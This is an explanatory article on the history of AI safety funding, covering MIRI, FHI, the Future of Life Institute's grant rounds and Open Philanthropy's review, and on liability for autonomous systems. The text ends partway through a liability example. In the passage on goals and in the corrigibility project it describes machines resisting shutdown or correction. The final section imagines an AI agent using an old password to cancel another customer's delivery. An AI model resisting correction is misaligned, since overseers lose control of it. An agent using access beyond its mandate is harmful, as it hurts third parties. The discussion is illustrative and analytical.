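# Concern about superintelligence and the funding of AI safety research and autonomous-systems law

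## The concern about superintelligence and its first donors, 2000 to 2014

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Since about 2000, donors who fear that such a system could escape human control have paid for research on preventing harm from AI, a field known as AI safety. Some have also paid legal scholars to study autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A mathematician had already described the core of the donors' fear in a few sentences in the 1960s. For the first ten years, donations supported only a handful of people.

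### The argument for concern

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good (1966) was hopeful about this, and opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by writing that human survival depended on building the machine early. But in his best-known sentence, quoted in full in the chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, he wrote that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

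Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the first organisation in the field, later recast Good's paragraph as a question about how much a machine's intelligence grows when the machine reinvests it. In a simple model, an improvement of size 1 leads to another of size r, then one of size r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total gain levels off at 1/(1 − r), so with r = 0.5 the total is twice the first improvement. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, so he in effect assumed that r stays high.

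The danger of a very intelligent machine comes from its goals, not from its intelligence alone. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It is not hostile to people, but it can use the materials they need to live. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives such as self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, whatever its final goal. The paperclip machine, for example, would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off.

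Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote out the full chain as he understood it from the Singularity Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found:

1. There is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that ranks possible outcomes, and will act to bring about the outcome that ranks highest.
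3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world accordingly, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so a utility function that nobody has designed with great care will be a disastrous one.
5. Researchers should therefore work out, before anyone builds the machine, how to give it goals in harmony with human ones. The institute called such a machine "Friendly".

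### The doubts

Karnofsky did not accept this chain of reasoning. GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and he was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute.

His main complaint was about step 2. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action. He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that a superhuman tool would have no goals of its own and so no motive to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky had already written, in answer to a similar suggestion, that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to pick good answers out of an enormous space of bad ones. Karnofsky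 found this vague. Other people told him that someone would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible precaution was security against such people. That reply concedes much of the objection. He was reasoning from the software of 2012, and the safety of tools does not protect anyone once developers find agents more useful or more profitable.

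Karnofsky also doubted that there would be a sudden jump. Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one domain after another. He thought these programs might change the world so much before a general system arrived that any theory written beforehand would be useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought the institute's scenario was more specific than it looked, because it needed many separate assumptions to hold. (Five independent assumptions with an 80% chance each are all true only about a third of the time.) He put the probability at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

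Others had already objected that superhuman AI might be too far off to matter yet, might be less powerful than the institute supposed, or might prefer to bargain with people rather than attack them. Karnofsky thought these objections weaker than his own and wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if they had been the only ones. The argument about timing went on for years. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used his own survey of AI researchers to dispute the forecasts in a book by Bostrom. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe answered that the case for early work had always rested on the unpredictable and possibly irreversible consequences of switching on something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, not on superintelligence being imminent.

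Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the people he was criticising on one point. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute built its Friendly machine and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof that it was safe. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He therefore shared much of the institute's fear, but he rejected its remedy and, with it, the case for funding the institute.

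Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, since with the whole human future at stake even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of 8,000 lives. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's Mugging, because it would justify giving money to anyone who promises a large enough benefit, however weak the evidence. Karnofsky rejected the argument and pointed out that the institute's most prominent figures did too, but Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied primarily on it.

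### The first organisations and who paid for them

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute changed its official mission in 2007 to developing "safe, stable" general AI. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name it still uses.

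Its first prominent donor was Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. He led a fundraising drive over the winter of 2005–06 that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and then joined the board of advisors. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, put up a $125,000 match five years later. The sums were small and the management was weak. In 2009 the institute found that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Its later accounts come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*:

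| Year | Revenue | of which contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,584,114 | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $2,277,661 | $1,764,736 |

(In 2014 a loss on the sale of assets pulled revenue below contributions.)

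Some of this money did not come from people worried about AI. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology, and sold it in December 2012. Its income from services then fell from $295,086 to $1,203 in a year, which suggests that nearly all of it had come from the Summit. Thiel's motives are also uncertain. Karnofsky had heard him speak at the Summits and got the impression that he disagreed with the institute, since he seemed to want faster innovation in general. Karnofsky wrote that perhaps Thiel gave because he liked the conference or ambitious technology. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving at $1,627,000. His last gifts in the field apparently date from 2015, so most of that sum was given in these early years. Tallinn's total is almost the same, $1,631,447, but he is still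 an active donor and the list does not separate early gifts from late ones.

The second organisation, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), owed its start to a donor with much broader interests. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, a small part of which paid for the new institute. Martin believed that many interwoven challenges would make or break civilisation in the 21st century. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, reports in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Martin's school at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million for 2006–2012 and a further £1.2 million for 2012–2014. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for work on systemic risk in insurance.

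AI was not FHI's main subject at first. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. With only three salaried researchers besides the director, FHI sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom was writing a book about existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Martin had funded FHI to study the long-term future, and its researchers settled on superintelligence later.

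Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to its backers' 2013 *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's first executive director.

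Ordinary research funders mostly did not fund this work, so without its first donors it would probably have gone unfunded. Sandberg notes that such funders prefer work with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the newsletter Transformer that until recently most academics regarded research on it as "very fringe".

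### Effective altruism, and the difference between AI safety and AI ethics

A larger pool of donors was forming in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, helped found the movement and co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge 10% of their earnings. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, listed four causes for the movement: poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and the growth of the movement itself. AI safety came under the third. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, effective altruists account for only a small part of the work on global health or animal welfare but dominate AI safety. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, perhaps the best-known donor associated with the movement. Although Karnofsky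 had refused in 2012, he already thought existential risk a promising cause, and Open Philanthropy, which he went on to run, became MIRI's largest listed donor.

AI safety in this sense grew out of worry about very capable future systems. AI ethics is a separate research community that studies the social harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and lack of accountability. Their subjects overlap, but the two communities have had different funders and have often disagreed.

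### What changed in 2014

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, which was published in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race.

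The main steps of the argument were in print by 2008, and the famous people who voiced concern about superintelligence added no new ones. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford professor, set out the case carefully and at length in his book *Superintelligence*, and the famous names made it easier for AI researchers to discuss the subject without embarrassment. In January 2015 many of these researchers met in Puerto Rico with safety researchers, lawyers and economists. An open letter on research priorities followed, and the Future of Humanity Institute soon reported that it had more than 5,000 signatures. Elon Musk also promised $10 million for research grants.

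The effect on budgets took longer to appear. Contributions to MIRI fell slightly in 2014, then rose by 28% in 2015 and by 44% in 2016. Sandberg dates a substantial increase in FHI's funding to the book's success. It is impossible to say how much of this growth the book caused, because AI was also improving quickly in these years and would have drawn attention anyway.

### How to read a grant figure

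From 2015 onwards, most of the money came as formal grants, and published totals often mix figures from different stages of a grant. Typically, an applicant submits a proposal, and staff or outside reviewers recommend a sum. The funder then commits the money and disburses it, sometimes in yearly instalments. The recipient may take years to spend it. The same grant can appear as recommended in one list, committed in another and disbursed in a third, so adding the lists together counts it three times.

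The gaps between stages can be large. Open Philanthropy once recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI "over two years", so counting it all in the year of the announcement would double the annual rate. At Oxford, FHI staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2018 was never spent, because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze it.

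Money that passes through more than one donor or fund can also be counted twice. In MIRI's list of contributors, donors' totals include the matching funds their gifts attracted, so the same dollar can appear under two names. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to Musk's grant pool in August 2015, and that sum is part of both its own giving and the pool's.

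## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants programme

The first open competition for AI safety grants grew out of the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before, organised the meeting and then ran the competition, mostly with volunteers. In July it picked 37 teams to share about $7 million over up to three years. For comparison, MIRI spent $1.65 million in all of 2015. Most of the new money came from Elon Musk, and many of the recipients were established computer scientists from outside the small group that had sustained the field until then.

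### From the conference to the call for proposals

Tallinn paid for the conference, which 79 people attended. The organisers admitted no journalists and let participants repeat each other's remarks only with permission, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. On the Sunday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The next morning, lawyers and ethicists discussed the legal framework for autonomous systems. The organisers noted that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 road deaths in the United States each year, carmakers would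 face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved.

The open letter that followed asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which people could support without believing in an intelligence explosion. It had 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. Musk announced his $10 million in mid-January and gave the letter as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He had already called AI the biggest existential threat three months earlier, but the letter may have persuaded him that serious researchers would take the money. Most of the donation was to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Cambridge centre for existential risk, CSER (2015), which had helped organise the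 conference.

The Future of Life Institute then issued a request for proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded research that only made AI more capable and gave priority to work on keeping AI robust and beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet that test by studying much more advanced AI directly, or a present-day problem whose solution looked like a first step towards controlling it. Almost any work on reliable software could pass for such a step, so the clause later made it hard to tell new safety research from old research under a new name.

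The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. Its sample questions in law included who should be liable for an autonomous system and whether some autonomous weapons should be illegal. It also wanted to fund work that would otherwise not happen. According to the call, a good candidate for a grant would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA (the US Department of Defense's research agency) or a company's laboratory.

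### How the panel chose

Applicants for project grants submitted a 300- to 500-word summary by 1 March. A panel screened the summaries and invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel ranked them in late June by expected benefit per dollar. Universities could keep at most 15% of a grant for overheads. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers requested $105 million and 16 people reviewed the applications. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the awards totalled about 6% of the money requested.

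Open Philanthropy followed the process closely because it was considering adding money. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, read first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, a technical advisor who now heads the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with only $6 million available, the panel would have to reject some promising proposals. In May Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million, and in June its representatives attended the panel's final meeting. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

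The extra money also solved an accounting problem. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk had capped his share at $6 million and required the institute to spread it over three years at $2 million a year. If the panel committed the full $2 million in the first year and a quarter of it went to one-year projects, only $1.5 million of commitments would carry over into each of the next two years. The programme would then spend $5 million and leave $1 million unspent. Part of Lempel's solution was to ask applicants to stretch their budgets over three years, and he helped redesign about ten of them.

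Some of the institute's choices probably put off good applicants. After the first round, its staff emailed finalists that a $250,000 project had a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. Open Philanthropy thought that this pressure and the length of the full proposals might have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and that this might explain why some of the newest topics, such as deep learning, had so few grants. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading systems, appears in only two of the 32 project summaries, Fuxin Li's and Kaj Sotala's. Those two projects together received $141,642, about 2% of the money.

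Several people involved in the process had personal or professional ties. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the administration, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and five applicants had links to it. He was also a friend and former colleague of one of the Open Philanthropy staff who took part in the decision. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its former head, Luke Muehlhauser, by then worked for GiveWell. At least 13 of the 37 lead recipients appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, and their awards add up to about half the total. Without one very large grant to Bostrom, people in the photograph make up about a third of the recipients and received about a third of the money. Open Philanthropy thought that the panel had judged on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety community. Outsiders can't check this because the rejected proposals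 are confidential.

### Reconciling the totals

Published figures for the programme range from $6.5 million to $11 million. They mostly measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11 million | Musk's full pledge of $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 |
| About $7 million | The first round's budget: $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 amounts in the list of recommended awards |
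| $6.5 million | The total on the institute's current page about the programme |
| About $2.6 million | Research grants paid in 2015, mostly first instalments |

The first two figures come from the Future of Life Institute's July announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million later on whatever areas looked most promising. Its annual report put the amount awarded at $7.1 million, which is closer to the budget than to the list of awards. Musk's rule about equal yearly spending may explain some of the gap of almost half a million dollars between the report and the list. The figure in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* is a further $200,000 lower, perhaps because some instalments went unpaid. In the press, Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, described the $7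 million as part of Musk's $10 million, which leaves out Open Philanthropy's share. The best figure for the size of the first round is $6.7 million, because it is the only one that readers can reproduce by adding up the individual grants.

### What the institute funded

The largest award by far, $1.5 million or 22% of the total, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Bostrom. This was the most the call allowed for a centre. Bostrom proposed to work out policies for governments and companies before AI exceeds human ability in most domains, arguing that policy for earlier technologies such as nuclear fission came too late. Four grants totalling $448,807 funded conferences and education, including a workshop on reasoning skills for 45 AI students and a summer programme for gifted teenagers.

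The other 32 awards went to research projects, with a median of about $130,000. They ranged from $20,000, for Sotala's study of whether machines can learn human-like concepts, to $342,727 for Russell. The call had suggested $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but ten awards were below that range and none came near $500,000. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace for AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

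Grouped by the main subject of the published summaries, the 37 awards look like this:

| Main subject | Awards | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at or above human level | 10 | $2,487,487 | 37% |
| Reliability, verification, security and explanation | 10 | $1,660,144 | 25% |
| Human values, ethics and oversight in machines | 8 | $1,364,939 | 20% |
| Economics, work and finance | 4 | $545,318 | 8% |
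| Law, weapons, research ethics and education | 5 | $646,942 | 10% |

Some of the placements are debatable. Russell's project and two others mention machines smarter than people in passing, so a looser count would put 13 awards in the first row. On either count, most of the programme was not about superintelligence. Bostrom's centre received 60% of the money in the first row, and excluding it reduces the row's share of the remaining funds to 19%. The eight research projects in the row averaged about $109,000, compared with $166,000 for the ten on reliability and related topics.

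The reliability projects did not depend on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Alex Aiken of Stanford wanted to write programs that come with proofs of their own correctness, and Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne wanted tools for testing whether an attacker can fool a learning system. Michael Wellman of Michigan studied how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets. The legal awards also addressed near-term problems, with Peter Asaro working on liability and Heather Roff on human control of weapons. By contrast, Seth Baum planned to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimate the probability of each. Ramana Kumar studied a logical obstacle to safe self-improvement. Ideally, a machine would prove that its smarter successor's reasoning is sound before relying on it, but Kurt Gödel proved that no sufficiently strong and consistent system of proof can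 establish its own consistency.

### Three technical projects

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000, partly to study "corrigible" agents, meaning machines that let their programmers correct them. If the paperclip machine expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and none if its programmers change the goal to staples, it has a reason to resist the change. Offering it a bonus for accepting doesn't obviously help. A bonus worth less than 100 paperclips is too small, and a bonus worth more gives the machine a reason to provoke a correction. Fallenstein's team planned to improve simplified mathematical models of agents that have no incentive to resist. They also wanted to work on what they called ontology identification. For example, a machine whose goal refers to people, but whose model of the world contains only atoms, has to work out which arrangements of atoms are people.

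In their proposal, they compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's. He derived the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, long before anyone could fly a rocket into space. The comparison holds only if the models capture what matters about machines that nobody has built yet, which Karnofsky had doubted in 2012.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main association of AI researchers, received $200,000 for work on "unknown unknowns". Early AI programs played chess and solved puzzles in which they had complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle uncertainty they had anticipated. A deployed system can also be given inputs that its designers never considered, and it may then give wrong answers with high confidence. For instance, a program trained to tell cars from lorries will label a picture of a horse as one or the other.

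Dietterich's team proposed to extend conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of answers instead of one, chosen so that the set contains the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. The program scores how badly a new example fits each possible answer and compares those scores with the scores of past examples. The 95% guarantee depends on new examples resembling old ones, so the team wanted to build the score from anomaly-detection methods. A horse shown to a program trained on only two other categories would then fit neither, and the program could ask a person for help. For programs that plan actions, the team wanted to put safety ahead of reward. If one plan earns 10 points with a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome, and another earns 7 points with no such chance, a program that maximises average points may choose the first. Under Dietterich's rule, it would discard that plan and then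 look for the best of the rest.

Russell's project at Berkeley was about learning what people want by watching what they do. The simplest method assumes that people always choose the best action for their goals and infers their goals from their actions, so every failure looks like a choice. In his summary, Russell pointed out that people's failure to cure cancer doesn't mean they don't care about it. The machine needs a model of human limits to distinguish people who don't want something from people who want it but can't do it. The machine is also limited, so it must decide how long to spend working out people's preferences before acting. Owain Evans at Oxford worked on the related problem of inferring the preferences of people who procrastinate or act on impulse, with a grant of $227,212.

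The problems Russell and Dietterich address arise in present-day software and would matter more in a more capable machine. The call had asked for this kind of overlap, and the overlap explains how donors who worried about superintelligence and researchers who did not could agree on the same grant.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Most of the detailed evidence about results comes from Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written about a year and a half after the projects began. The update states its uncertainty openly, but it is not an independent evaluation, because its judgements are mostly those of Lempel and Dewey, who had both helped run the selection, and the institute's staff read the text before publication.

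Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed they would have failed without him. The panel funded four of the ten and rejected four, and the other two failed or withdrew. Lempel and Dewey took the four successes as a sign that his presence was probably useful.

About eight of the 37 funded projects were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops for the whole programme. The workshop figure includes events that recipients only took part in, so it measures exposure more than output.

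The reviewers also sorted many of the projects by how valuable they seemed, but did not name most of them. Dewey thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise and good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway, and two went to a rationality training centre and its summer programme, which Open Philanthropy later funded directly. These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 awards.

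The small budgets surprised the reviewers. Many projects ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost. Dividing the $6.7 million total by 37 teams and three years gives almost the same figure, but the grant to Bostrom's centre raises that average. The 32 research projects alone would average about $50,000 a year over three years. With that much money, a professor can pay for part of a student's time or add a topic to an existing project, but can hardly start a new research group.

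The reviewers' main worry, which had grown, was that researchers would describe a proposal in terms of AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. They gave no examples, and the public summaries don't show whether this happened. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, for instance, proposed to adapt KeYmaera, a verification tool he had already used to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to systems that rely more heavily on AI. Building on a tool that works is sensible, and the new application may be just what a safety funder wants, but an outsider can't tell from the resulting papers alone how much the grant changed the researcher's work.

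### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For Open Philanthropy's money, the natural starting point is the eight projects below the line. Dividing $1,186,000 by eight gives $148,250, almost exactly the average size of a research project in the programme, so eight is a plausible number of additional projects. It is still an upper estimate. Without the extra money, the panel might have funded some of the eight by trimming other budgets, in which case Open Philanthropy partly paid for larger grants elsewhere. Some of the eight might also have found another funder. If three would have gone ahead anyway, for example, the cost of each additional project rises from about $148,000 to $237,000.

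Amodei's influence has to be calculated differently because, with a fixed budget, each project he helped through displaced another. His contribution was the difference in quality between his four projects and the ones they displaced. Nobody has published enough about the rejected proposals to estimate that difference. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth his time.

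The effect of Musk's $6 million should be measured against having no programme at all, because nobody else was offering to fund such a competition. The clearest additions are the nine promising projects, about a quarter of the awards, that the reviewers thought unlikely to have happened otherwise. The eight grants within effective altruism probably added less, because the recipients were already committed to the subject. The effect among academics depends on how common relabelling was, which is unknown. The programme had produced at most 43 additional papers by then, because a paper that acknowledges the institute's support is not additional if a professor would have written it anyway.

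Open Philanthropy wanted talented academics to feel that applying to the field's first formal competition had been worthwhile, and it hoped the competition would make the subject respectable. It had never expected papers to be the main benefit. These other effects could be larger than the research, but they are harder to attribute. Lempel and Dewey judged that their own grant had contributed relatively little to them, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

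### Did government agencies follow?

The reviewers suggested that the programme might also have influenced two US government agencies with far larger budgets. On 28 August 2015, eight weeks after the institute announced its awards, the NSF invited proposals on systems that monitor themselves, recognise their limits and predict their own failures. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had argued for wording like that of the institute's call, and an NSF programme director, Hector Muñoz-Avila, had contacted him partly because of the January open letter. This account is second-hand, but it includes the names of the people involved and a plausible route. It is better evidence that the letter had an effect than that the grants did, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the grants contributed at all.

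The effect was also modest. In the NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), the agency official Jim Kurose wrote that the invitation was "neither a special competition nor a new program". Proposals would compete with all others in the same programme for its existing budget, so the letter at most redirected some money that the NSF would have spent anyway. Kurose attributed the invitation to growing interest among researchers and did not mention the institute or superintelligence.

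The NSF's invitation also weakens the case for some of the institute's own grants, because the institute had meant to fund work that was a poor fit for the NSF. Kurose placed self-diagnosis and measures of uncertainty within the scope of an existing programme, and both are close to what Dietterich and several other recipients proposed. Those researchers could perhaps have applied to the NSF for the same work. They might not have succeeded, but this part of the field was less neglected than research on corrigible agents, which the NSF had not invited.

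The evidence about DARPA is much weaker. Its managers planned a programme on "explainable" AI in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and began the four-year research phase in 2017. Open Philanthropy thought that publicity around the institute's competition might have contributed, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about a causal link. The subject overlaps with the $200,000 that the institute gave Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon for robots that explain their actions. But DARPA had a sufficient reason of its own, since successful machine-learning systems could not explain their decisions. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to produce systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. The intended users included intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous systems. The programme's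 managers later recalled that the press in 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence, which shows that they noticed the debate but not that it moved them to act, let alone that a set of grants averaging under $200,000 did.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt certainly used money from the programme for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought that the workshop had helped to build the field, but they were assessing a colleague, because Steinhardt was also one of its technical advisors.

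### The 2018 round and later grants

In July 2018 the institute spent more of Musk's pledge on a second round of grants, narrowed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed ten grants averaging $200,000, about a third more than the average for research projects in 2015. The two largest, at $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI, then at Yale, and to Marcus Hutter in Australia for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The Anh Han of Teesside University got $224,747 to model what would make competing developers keep to a safety agreement. Together, the two rounds account for at most about $8 million of the $10 million Musk pledged.

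Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, described the change as a deliberate move from diverse topics to the safety and strategy of general AI. A narrower subject makes relabelling harder but does not prevent it. Dorsa Sadigh's $250,000 project at Stanford, on safe learning and verification for systems in which people and AI interact, could have fit within ordinary robotics. Two people won grants in both rounds. Evans had worked on human values from the start, but Stefano Ermon of Stanford moved from guarantees about probabilistic reasoning in 2015 to "value alignment" in 2018. The donors had hoped for this kind of change, but it is impossible to tell from the titles alone how much of the research changed too.

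The institute has since funded people as well as projects. Its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, support doctoral students who work on "AI existential safety". Under the terms for students starting in 2022, a fellow at a university in the US, UK or Canada gets tuition, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research costs, for five years. At the full rate, that comes to $250,000 before tuition, which is more than the institute gave 27 of the 32 research projects it funded in 2015. New doctoral students also have little earlier work to relabel, although the fellowship is open to existing students who would otherwise lack money for the subject.

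The Future of Life Institute expanded the fellowships in 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), and was still recruiting two years later. The listing site Granted AI gives a deadline of 21 November 2025 for a recent round, with the stipend unchanged at $40,000. By then the institute, which had been a volunteer group in 2015, had more than 35 full-time staff and did policy work and public campaigns as well as making grants. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), published in May, staff wrote that the field was still short of money and that they saw considerable room to increase their grantmaking in the coming years.

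## Who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm

Liability law determines who has to pay when a person's conduct or a company's product harms someone else. Courts usually look for a person who was careless, or who could at least have seen the harm coming. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute awarded Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, a three-year grant of $116,974 to study what should happen when a machine acting on its own causes harm and no such person exists.

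Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, traced the difficulty to a combination of two features. The first is unpredictability. A manufacturer is normally responsible for dangers that it knew about, that a reasonable person would have foreseen, or that standard industry practice would have revealed. Engineers can test a program that stops learning before it goes on sale, but the behaviour of one that keeps learning depends on data nobody has seen yet. The second is what Asaro called "causal agency without legal agency", meaning that the machine can cause harm but nobody can sue or punish it. A person who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable for the harm, whereas an autonomous system may do damage when no person is controlling it.

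Asaro thought that if unpredictability were the only problem, courts could cope by charging whoever had introduced it. The lawyer Matthew Scherer pointed out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that developers often introduce it on purpose. He described C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from tissue samples. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Customers want such systems because the systems find what people miss. A developer who sells this ability can hardly claim that surprising behaviour was unintended, even if nobody could have predicted the specific behaviour.

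### One loss under five kinds of law

Suppose a wine merchant tells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to get a late shipment delivered by Friday, and then goes home. The agent finds an old password for the carrier's booking system and uses it to cancel a florist's delivery, which frees a refrigerated lorry for the wine. Flowers worth $80,000 rot in a warehouse. The merchant never asked for this, and the developer never saw the agent do anything like it in testing.

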